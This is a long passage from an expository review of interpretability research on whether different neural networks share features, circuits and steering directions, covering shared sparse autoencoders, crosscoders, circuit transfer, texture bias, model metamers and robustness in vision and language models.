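Researchers usually train and label a new sparse autoencoder for each model. Ognev and colleagues designed SharedSAE so that the same labels would apply to several models. They trained it on models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families.

These models split text into different tokens. For example, one may treat "1989" as a single token, while another splits it into "198" and "9". SharedSAE therefore divides the text at points where a token ends in all four models, and uses each model's activations at those points.

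SharedSAE uses one numbered list of 32,768 dictionary entries for four models, and the same entries are active in all four. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so an entry has a different direction in each model. Each encoder scores every entry. SharedSAE rescales the four sets of scores to the same overall size, adds them up and activates the 128 entries with the highest totals. Without the rescaling, Gemma's much larger activations gave it 93% of the weight in this selection. Each decoder learns to rebuild its own model's activations from each of the four models' scores separately. In half of the training steps, SharedSAE selects the 128 entries using only one randomly chosen model's scores, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is running.

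SharedSAE explained an average of 80.3% of the variance in the activations when used with one model at a time. Separate autoencoders explained 83.1%, so the shared one explained 96.6% as much.

The models may agree only because the training made them agree. When they select entries jointly, the same entries are active in all of them by construction. With joint selection, an earlier shared-dictionary method called SPARC had a median correlation between models of 0.94, slightly above SharedSAE's 0.90. Ognev and colleagues therefore had each model select entries on its own. SPARC's median fell to zero, mostly because of entries that were rarely active, while SharedSAE's fell only to 0.79. That is 1.8 times the median of 0.43 for the best matches between separate autoencoders. On average, all four models had 59 of their 128 selected entries in common, compared with about 3 by chance.

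This test weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the encoders had already learned to agree. The requirement to rebuild the other models' activations accounts for some of that agreement, since dropping it in a smaller experiment cut the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. Some of the remaining 0.70 may also come from training, because the models still chose entries together half the time.

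### Attaching a new model

A better test is to add a model that had no influence on the dictionary. Ognev and colleagues froze the original encoders, decoders and labels, and trained only an encoder and decoder for the new model, using the entries that the original models selected for each text. They tested this by leaving out each of the four models in turn and attaching it afterwards. On average, the attached model did about 98% as well as with its own autoencoder. Hunyuan-1.8B, a model from another company, did 101% as well. Qwen3.5-2B reached 97%, although three-quarters of its blocks replace standard attention with linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text.

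The new model's encoder still learned to imitate the other encoders' choices. The result shows that the existing entries can describe a new model's activations, but not that researchers would have arrived at the same list if they had started with that model.

The labels also seem to carry over. For 90 entries, the researchers wrote a separate label from each model's most strongly activating text before comparing the four. All four labels named the same concept in 88 cases, but the researchers had picked the 90 from entries that already behaved alike across models. In a broader sample of 100 entries, a shared label met their standard of clarity in only 10.6% of the cases they checked, about as often as labels for separate autoencoders. So a good label is likely to be reusable, but most entries don't have one.

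The entries differed more in their effects on behaviour than in their meanings. When the researchers strengthened an entry in two models and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most in each, the lists typically had 19% in common, compared with none for mismatched entries. This underestimates the agreement because it misses translations. For example, an entry for rock layers promoted English words in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen3. In a separate steering test, entries for some topics moved all four models' writing towards the topic, but entries that detect particular tokens, such as the names of months, had no such effect in any of them.

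Atlas alignment reuses labels with less work by fitting a map from the new model's activations into the space of a dictionary that researchers have already labelled. In Ognev and colleagues' version, a linear map explained 69% as much of Gemma's variance as Gemma's own autoencoder, while a newly trained encoder and decoder explained 98% as much. The entries' activations agreed with the original models' almost as well under the linear map (0.72) as under the trained encoder and decoder (0.79), so the map may be good enough for reading labels even though it loses a lot of detail. Ognev and colleagues developed a competing method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

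### Crosscoders and separately trained models

A crosscoder is also a sparse autoencoder with one dictionary for several models, but researchers mostly use it to find differences between them. It computes a single list of active entries from all the models' activations and gives each entry a decoder vector in every model. If an entry's vector is much longer in one model than in the others, researchers count the entry as specific to that model.

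Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, used a crosscoder to compare a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, with a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. Both models had five layers, used the same number of weights per token, and were trained on the same billion tokens of code, scientific papers and stories. The crosscoder found 18,940 shared entries (about 82% of the total), 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the mixture-of-experts model.

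That percentage is hard to trust. In an earlier attempt with a standard crosscoder, many "shared" entries had nearly perpendicular directions in the two models, and Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that the method overstates sharing. But separately trained models have their own axes, so a feature they share can easily have perpendicular directions. To correct for the supposed overstatement, the researchers forced a chosen set of entries to use the same direction in both models, which assumes that the axes correspond. The entries also didn't fall into clear groups, so the counts depend on the chosen cutoff, and nobody checked what the entries meant.

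The method is easier to justify for checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved during training, because later copies inherit the axes of earlier ones. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on checkpoints of three models and estimated how much removing each entry would hurt the model's ability to choose the right verb form at each checkpoint.

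In Pythia-1B, accuracy on this task rose from near chance to over 90% by 4 billion tokens and stayed stable until training ended at 286 billion, but the features behind it kept changing. An entry for the noun "woman" had 55% of its total effect across three checkpoints at 1 billion tokens, 10% at 4 billion and 34% at the end. An entry for prepositions had almost all its effect at the end. A finding about which features matter can therefore go out of date even if the model's behaviour doesn't change.

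### The same circuit with different parts

One especially well-understood language-model circuit completes sentences like "After Ann and Ben had lunch, Ben handed the bill to" with "Ann". It consists mainly of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some heads detect that "Ben" has appeared twice. A second group uses this information to steer a third group, the name-mover heads, away from "Ben", and the name-movers then copy "Ann" into the answer.

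Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed this circuit through training in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, and other heads took over, but the circuit still carried out the same steps. To check this, the researchers disrupted the heads thought to perform each step and compared the effect with that of disrupting every component that could have contributed. Those heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect at every model size and throughout training once the circuit had formed.

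Even within this one family, the smallest model lacked one type of head that detects repeated names, and larger models used more components. The same type of head can also have opposite effects in different families. Heads that suppress repeated words made the right name less likely in GPT-2, where researchers first described the circuit, but in Pythia heads of the same type suppressed the wrong name and so improved the answer.

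Later results are more mixed. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) cites a study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, in which the standard methods still located the important components but researchers only partly understood what they represented. It also cites a finding that circuits in larger models are denser and harder to isolate. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared models of about a billion parameters from different families on the name task. The models used different heads for the task, and the kind of attention pattern that mattered also differed. On another task, searches for heads with the right pattern found heads that mainly attend to the start of the text, and only removing heads one by one revealed the mistake.

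Overlap between circuits is also hard to interpret without a baseline. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for different versions of one task, in one model, shared on average only 30% to 66% of their most important connections. In one case, the circuit for a task recovered 93% of the model's behaviour, while a circuit from another version of the same task recovered 39%. There is little reason to expect circuits from two different models to agree more closely than these. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits described using whole heads and blocks were much more consistent than those described using neurons or features, but it also reports a trade-off between consistency and task specificity.

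### Predicting a larger model's circuit

If small and large models use corresponding components, a circuit from the small model should help predict the circuit in the large one. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, using a table of weights to convert importance scores for the small model's components into scores for the large model's. To train the table, they ran the large model on prompts with the relevant information altered, restored the normal activations of components with high converted scores, and adjusted the table's weights until the large model gave its normal answer. They could then convert the small model's scores for a new task without searching the large model for that task's circuit.

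They measured how much of the normal behaviour the chosen components preserved, averaged over circuits of different sizes. These results are for multiple-choice questions, using the best of their training settings. The last column shows the transferred circuit's gain over a random circuit, as a share of the gain from searching the large model directly.

| Small and large model | Random | Transferred | Direct search | Share of the gain |
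| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

Shao and colleagues report higher recovery, between 28% and 103%, because they divide the transferred score by the direct score without subtracting the random baseline. The only complete success was also the only case where the direct search did poorly, so it may be due more to a weak comparison than to a strong match.

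Part of the gain doesn't depend on the small model's circuit. When the researchers shuffled the circuit's scores before converting them, the result for easy science questions was still 0.40, compared with 0.47 without shuffling. The table had evidently learned which components of the large model matter for many tasks. But for subtraction, shuffling removed the whole gain, so the small model's circuit did provide useful information for that task.

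There is less evidence about recurrent models. Mamba has no attention heads, so findings about heads can't literally apply to it. But Wang, Ge and colleagues found induction circuits in both Mamba and transformers, which suggests that a strategy can carry over even when its components have no counterpart in the other model.

### Why detectors and steering directions transfer differently

Researchers can use a direction to detect a concept, by taking a sum of the activations weighted by the direction, or to steer the model, by adding the direction to the activations. The same direction may need to be translated differently to another model for each use.

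Suppose layer B in one model holds the same two quantities as layer A in another, but with the first one doubled, so that *b*₁ = 2*a*₁ and *b*₂ = *a*₂. A probe in A computes *a*₁ + *a*₂. The equivalent probe in B computes *b*₁/2 + *b*₂, so the weights change from (1, 1) to (0.5, 1). Adding 1 to both quantities in A corresponds to adding 2 to *b*₁ and 1 to *b*₂, so the steering direction changes from (1, 1) to (2, 1). If B were only a rotated copy of A, the probe's weights and the steering direction would change in the same way.

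Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared probing and steering in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They fitted linear maps between the models on neutral text and used them to transfer directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment. Each steering direction was the difference between the average activations for contrasting kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews. They compared steering effects at strengths that equally disturbed the target model's predictions on unrelated text.

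Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target's own probes. Transferred steering directions kept 44% to 93% of the effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. But nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance. The target's own probes were also nearly perfect, which makes small losses hard to see. On a scale that corrects for this, the transferred probes kept 65% to 79% and still did better than steering in nine comparisons. The maps fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, so some of the loss may come from the maps rather than a difference between the models.

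A good probe isn't necessarily a good steering direction, even within one model. When used for steering, the best probe for truthfulness changed the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference between average activations did.

Steering results also vary from one concept to another. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) took directions that change the language of a response in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and transferred them to a 9-billion-parameter one. They worked well for some languages and poorly for others, so an average would have been misleading. A separate technical problem is that the formula in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) adds the map's constant term to the transferred direction. That term should cancel, because a steering direction is a difference between two activations.

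For individual words, an even simpler map, a rotation, may be enough. For each word, Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, calculated the direction in a layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation between two models on some words and tested it on others. Between language models, directions transferred by the rotation had 92% of the steering effect of those transferred by an unrestricted linear map. Because both sets of directions were transferred, this figure doesn't show how much of the effect of the target model's own directions was lost.

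The rotation also worked between text and images. The researchers took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in a Llama model trained only on text, rotated it and added it to the image-processing part of a Qwen model. The Qwen model then answered "elephant" when shown a photograph of a dog. Directions from language models also shifted the answers of image classifiers that had not been trained on text, and directions from the classifiers shifted the answers of language models.

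This is much stronger evidence of shared structure than similar activations, because the transferred direction changes what the second model does. But the result may not extend to directions for honesty or caution, because every language model has to produce words, and Murphy and Brostow fitted their map using words that both models knew. Sadeghi and Becker found that probes and steering directions each needed a different translation to transfer well, so the activations in their models are not simply rotated copies of one another.

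### Reusing a finding step by step

Suppose a researcher has found the name-mover heads in a small Pythia model and wants to know what they imply about an 8-billion-parameter model from another family. Before testing whether the larger model has the same mechanism, the researcher needs to specify what "the same" means. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways two mechanisms can be the same.

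| Kind of sameness | Claim about the larger model | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function | Some heads copy the right name | Holds in Pythia from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters |
| Development | They form after a similar amount of training | In Pythia, after 2 to 8 billion tokens |
| Position | They are at a similar depth | Individual heads swap roles during training |
| Relation | They depend on heads that detect the repeated name | Mostly holds in Pythia, with some variation in the inputs |
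| Configuration | Their weights have a similar geometry | Not tested for these heads |

Trott measured when and where a simple kind of attention head, which attends to the previous token, appeared in nine seeds of each of four small Pythia models. The heads appeared after roughly 2 billion tokens in all of them, but their positions varied considerably. A researcher should therefore expect to reuse findings about the heads' function and perhaps their relations, but not their locations.

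The researcher must next decide what to compare the result with. For this circuit, a suitable control is an equal number of random heads from the same layers. The researcher should also find the circuits for two versions of the task in the larger model, since the overlap between those circuits shows how much agreement is realistic. A shared label needs a different control, such as labels from mismatched entries. A steering direction should be compared with both a random direction and the target model's own direction, with strengths set so that all three have equal side effects.

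The researcher then runs a causal test in the larger model. Suppose the model normally scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one. Replacing the candidate heads' activations with those from a sentence in which the names are swapped cuts this lead to 1 point, while doing the same to random heads cuts it only to 3.6. The 2.6-point difference is good evidence that the candidates matter for this task. If the lead had hardly changed, the candidates might only resemble the smaller model's heads without doing the same job, or other heads might have compensated for them. The researcher would have to search the whole model before concluding that it works differently.

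Subtracting the effect of a random direction also gives a fair score for a transferred steering direction. If the transferred direction changes the behaviour by 1.1 points, the target model's own direction by 2 and a random direction by 0.2, the transferred direction has kept (1.1 − 0.2)/(2 − 0.2), or 50%, of the effect.

Even when a finding carries over, the researcher has to locate the heads again, check whether each one helps or hurts, and look for components the small model didn't have. The researcher also has to repeat the causal test after any further training. Studying the small model can't reveal features it never learned. For instance, someone who had catalogued Llama 3's number features would not have known to look for DeepSeek-V3's features for remainders after division by 7.

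## Do networks that agree on ordinary inputs use the same features?

Two networks can seem to share a feature when researchers test them only on inputs where two different features usually occur together. *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) gives the example of a unit in one network that detects cats' ears and a unit in another that detects cats' tails. Most photographs of cats show both. Suppose 50 of 100 photographs show a cat's ears, 45 of those also show its tail, and the other 50 show neither. The correlation between the two units is then about 0.905, and their linear CKA, which is the square of the correlation, is about 0.82.

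More photographs of the same kind would not reveal the difference. Researchers therefore make artificial inputs that separate features which normally occur together.

### Shape against texture

The best-known test of this kind is in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). The researchers generated 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. All four networks tested had classified the original pictures correctly. People and networks sorted the combined images into 16 categories, and the researchers counted the answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

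| Who or what classified the images | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96% | 4% |
| AlexNet | 43% | 57% |
| GoogLeNet | 31% | 69% |
| ResNet-50 | 22% | 78% |
| VGG-16 | 17% | 83% |

Olah and colleagues studied curve detectors in GoogLeNet, which is also called InceptionV1. A network can therefore have detectors for curves and object boundaries and still base most of its decisions here on texture. Finding the same feature in two networks doesn't show that it has the same influence in both.

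The training images explain much of this preference. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most objects' shapes, still had the right ImageNet category among its top five guesses 70% of the time, compared with 93% for an unrestricted ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every training image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. The restricted network reached only 10% on these images. An unrestricted ResNet-50 trained on them chose the shape in 81% of its shape-or-texture answers, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on the original images. Since the architecture was the same, the change came from which features helped to classify the training images, as the shared-pressures view would predict.

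### How strong is the preference for texture?

Later studies dispute the size of the effect. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the combined images are hard to recognise. When convolutional networks could choose from all their categories, they named the right shape 4% of the time and the right texture 21%. The usual score doesn't show how often a network fails, because it is a ratio. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

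Kim and colleagues made 6,000 new images that each show mainly a shape or mainly a texture, and measured how highly a network ranked the right category. A standard ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 on the older test, which puts the two cues in conflict, to 0.49 on the new one, where 0.5 means no preference. But the new test uses different categories for the two cues, such as clocks for shape and strawberries for texture, so the result depends partly on which categories are easier. It also measures only which cues a network *can* use, not which one it follows when they disagree.

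In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) instead weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up the shapes of small parts. They concluded that these networks depend mainly on local shape.

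However, the treatments were not equally strong. By the researchers' measures, this kind of smoothing left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. We therefore can't tell from the 80% and 28% figures which cue matters more. Comparing people with networks on the same images is safer, and people kept 76% of their accuracy after the finer shuffling.

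### The same pieces in a different order

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that doesn't make networks choose between shape and texture. Each pair of pictures uses the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A network scores only if it recognises both pictures, so it has to use the arrangement of the pieces. With nine categories, guessing would get both right once in 81 attempts.

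Among 86 models, two vision transformers of the same design had nearly equal ImageNet accuracy but differed widely in how many of the pairs they recognised. The one trained on labelled images had 76% accuracy on ImageNet and recognised 24% of the pairs. The one trained to match images with text had 75% accuracy and recognised 78% of the pairs. The best models approached human performance.

Training on repainted images hardly improved this score, though it greatly increased the preference for shape in the older test. So a network can become less dependent on texture without getting better at recognising whole shapes.

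The claim that vision networks follow texture no longer holds as a general rule. Kim and colleagues found that two families of large models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, rely more on shape than on texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks still mostly followed texture on a small set of images whose shape and texture conflict, but that language guidance during training shifted them towards shape.

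### Images that only one network recognises

The tests above require researchers to guess which features might differ. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) avoided this guess in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded one layer's activations for a photograph, then started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the image produced nearly the same activations. All later layers then match too, so the network gives both images the same label. They call the result a model metamer, after physically different lights that look the same to an animal.

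Any layer that discards information has metamers. For instance, a unit that adds two pixels can't distinguish brightnesses of 3 and 1 from brightnesses of 1 and 3. Recognising objects requires discarding some information, such as the direction of the light. The test shows whether a network discards the same information as people.

For ten standard vision networks, people could usually recognise metamers made from early layers. Their accuracy on metamers from the last layers fell close to chance (about 6%), and many of those images looked like noise. People did no better with metamers from networks trained without labels. They also did no better with metamers from networks trained on repainted images, so a preference for texture doesn't explain the failure.

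Other networks generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50 too. Most of these networks had learned from the same photographs and could classify ordinary pictures well, yet they were insensitive to different changes in an image. When a network's metamers were easier for people to recognise, they were usually also easier for other networks. Feather and colleagues infer that much of the difference between networks and people is specific to each network.

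People might have peculiarities of their own, but nobody can test this directly, because making metamers requires access to every activation. Feather and colleagues reply that some changes to training and architecture greatly reduced the networks' peculiarities, so recognition doesn't require as many. That is a good reason to think networks can improve, but it doesn't show that people have no peculiarities.

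### Changes that people barely notice

An adversarial example is the reverse of a metamer. A small change leaves a picture looking the same to people but alters the network's answer.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose a unit multiplies each number by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If every number changes by 1/255, the smallest step in a standard image file, and each change has the same sign as its weight, the sum rises by about 5.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift the sum by only 0.015. People would hardly notice either change. The first has a much larger effect because it adds a faint pattern across the whole image that matches the unit's weights.

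Networks share some of these sensitivities. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon note in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* that images designed to mislead one classifier often mislead classifiers with other architectures. Images designed to produce a *particular* wrong answer are less likely to produce that answer in other classifiers. Networks can therefore share features that people lack, perhaps because the networks learned the same regularities from the same photographs. This agreement isn't evidence that the networks represent the world as people do.

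*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes how Fort and colleagues tried to remove the difference. They gave a classifier several copies of each image at different resolutions and trained it to give consistent answers across them. The changes that could still mislead it made sense to people. The change that turned a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and made the cloud's white areas into snow, and the one that turned an elephant into a dinosaur made it green and added spikes. The post concludes that networks learn human-like concepts from internet images only if something in their design makes them treat different scales consistently.

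Jie Zhang and colleagues later designed attacks specifically for this method and removed most of the classifiers' measured robustness. Understandable changes are a sign that the features moved closer to human ones, but other differences remained.

### Does robust training make networks more alike?

The usual defence is adversarial training. At each step, the procedure searches for a small change to the input that misleads the network, then trains the network to give the right answer anyway. Feather and colleagues found that metamers from networks trained this way were easier to recognise, both for people and for other networks, though those from late layers were still harder to recognise than ordinary photographs.

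Jones and colleagues had reached a related result with a test that can tell whether a network recognizes cats by their ears or their tails. They start with a photograph, such as one of a toucan, and adjust it until the layer before the output responds as it does to a cat. If the network relies on tails, the result is a toucan with a cat's tail, and a network that relies on ears will not respond to it as it would to a cat. Across nine architectures, CKA between networks averaged 0.67 on ordinary images and was much lower on the adjusted ones.

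However, *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022) reports that networks with different architectures became more similar as they became more robust. Jones's modified universality hypothesis holds that different architectures learn similar features when the constraints on them are strong enough. If this is right, studying one robust network could reveal a lot about all the others. *Uncovering Universal Features* (2021), by Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, suggests that even a slightly robust network may help explain ordinary networks trained on the same kind of data.

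*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) repeated the comparison with four similarity measures and three sets of images. On ImageNet, more robust networks again had more similar representations. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-category version of ImageNet, only one of the four measures showed a significant trend for ordinary images. Similarity on inverted images rose with robustness on all three sets.

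On ordinary images, however, robust networks gave the same answer less often than standard ones. Part of the reason may be that they were less accurate. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76% to 63% at the highest level of robustness. Two networks that are each 76% accurate must both be right on at least 52% of images, so they must agree on at least that many. At 63% accuracy, the minimum is 26%. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that agreement rose relative to the range possible at each accuracy. The fall therefore shows that robust networks don't behave identically, but not that they became less alike in every sense.

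Much of the disagreement seems to arise in the final layer, which turns features into categories. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced that layer with a newly trained one and left the rest of each network unchanged, the modified networks agreed with each other more often than the original robust networks or the standard ones did. Networks with similar features can therefore give different answers, depending on how the final layer weighs those features.

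This supports a limited version of the hypothesis for interpretability. Robustness makes networks rely on more similar features, but findings about those features in one network may not predict another network's decisions.

### Similar representations and different reasoning

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) makes a similar argument about language models. It compares 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. Most of the comparisons use 14 of the models.

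| What they compared | Average CKA |
| --- | --- |
| Problems that at most four of the 14 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that at least ten solved | 0.830 |
| Layers before a classifier could predict whether the answer would be right | 0.875 |
| Layers after that point | 0.274 |
| Trained models in a separate comparison | 0.612 |
| Untrained models in the same comparison | 0.864 |

Usama and Chang conclude that models process their input similarly but reason differently. On average, models were more similar on hard problems than on easy ones, which shows that high CKA needn't mean that models have found the same correct solution. But the average difference was only 0.02, and it varied by subject, from 0.110 in science, 0.084 for misconceptions and 0.007 for common sense to −0.122 in mathematics. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics is different because it allows fewer correct methods.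 The contravariance principle would predict this, though they proposed the explanation after seeing the result.

The drop in later layers is harder to interpret. Another measurement in the same study gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is difficult to reconcile with 0.274. Also, the activations come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so they can't show how it reasons while writing an answer.

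Another experiment tested whether models use the information they share. A linear classifier trained to predict whether one model would answer correctly was right about other models 66% of the time, compared with 63% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant directions changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a larger test. Usama and Chang infer that the shared information has little influence. However, the models could still share a method for finding answers, because information that predicts whether an answer will be right may play no part in finding it.

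Chance levels probably don't fully explain why the untrained models had higher CKA than the trained ones, because the untrained models also shared more nearest neighbours (0.592 against 0.435). As with vision networks, a high score alone therefore isn't evidence of learning.

Usama and Chang go further and argue that training drives models apart. The control can't establish this, because training could replace one kind of agreement with another, as it did in the vision networks that Mahner and colleagues studied. Testing the claim would require comparing trained models with untrained ones directly and identifying what each group agrees about. The choice of layers also matters. The trained models' score of 0.612 is far below the other scores for whole sets of problems, so it probably comes from a different selection of layers.

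### The same picture with tangled internals

Networks can differ internally even when they give the same output for every input they are given. In 2025 Akarsh Kumar and colleagues studied small networks that each draw a single picture by taking the coordinates of a pixel and outputting its colour. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers then trained new networks in the ordinary way to draw the same pictures.

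The two networks' pictures of a skull, for example, looked almost identical. In the bred network, units followed the structure of the picture, and changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye. In the trained network, changing a weight tended to distort unrelated parts of the skull together. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. They suspect that large models have the same problem, but we can't tell from networks that each draw one picture, because large models have to handle many different inputs, which may favour reusable parts.

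The result doesn't contradict the theorems of Yamins and Nayebi, which require networks without redundant units. A network may have far more units than it needs for a single picture.

### Do the gaps shrink as models improve?

A believer in universality can reply that these differences are signs of immature networks, and some of the evidence supports this. With a modern training procedure, ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy after the finer shuffling instead of 28%, and a newer convolutional network kept 65%, not far below the human 76%. Bosch and colleagues cite the preference for texture as a systematic difference between networks and people that is hard to dismiss as error. Better training has removed much of this preference, so it is now a weaker example.

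But general improvement doesn't close every gap. The two transformers in the anagram test were about equally accurate on ImageNet, yet one recognised three times as many pairs. People could barely recognise metamers from the last layers, even when the networks had been trained on much larger datasets. Across 26 vision networks, how well people recognised the metamers was unrelated to how well the networks handled unusual images such as sketches and silhouettes (correlations of −0.16 and −0.17). These networks date from 2023 or earlier, so newer ones might do better.

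Even robustness to adversarial changes doesn't guarantee recognisable metamers. Feather and colleagues compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One had fixed Gabor filters and added noise at its input, in imitation of the visual cortex. The other blurred its activations slightly before reducing their resolution, which prevents fine detail from turning into false coarse patterns. People recognised the second network's metamers much more easily. Having the same first-layer features as an animal evidently doesn't make a network's later layers discard the same information as the animal's visual system.

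The gaps that have narrowed did so under particular kinds of training, such as training to match images with text or to resist adversarial changes. Other differences may be useful and need not disappear. Burgert and colleagues found that classifiers of everyday photographs rely most on shape, those of medical images on colour, and those of satellite and aerial images more on texture. If colour helps identify diseased tissue, a better medical classifier should keep using it.
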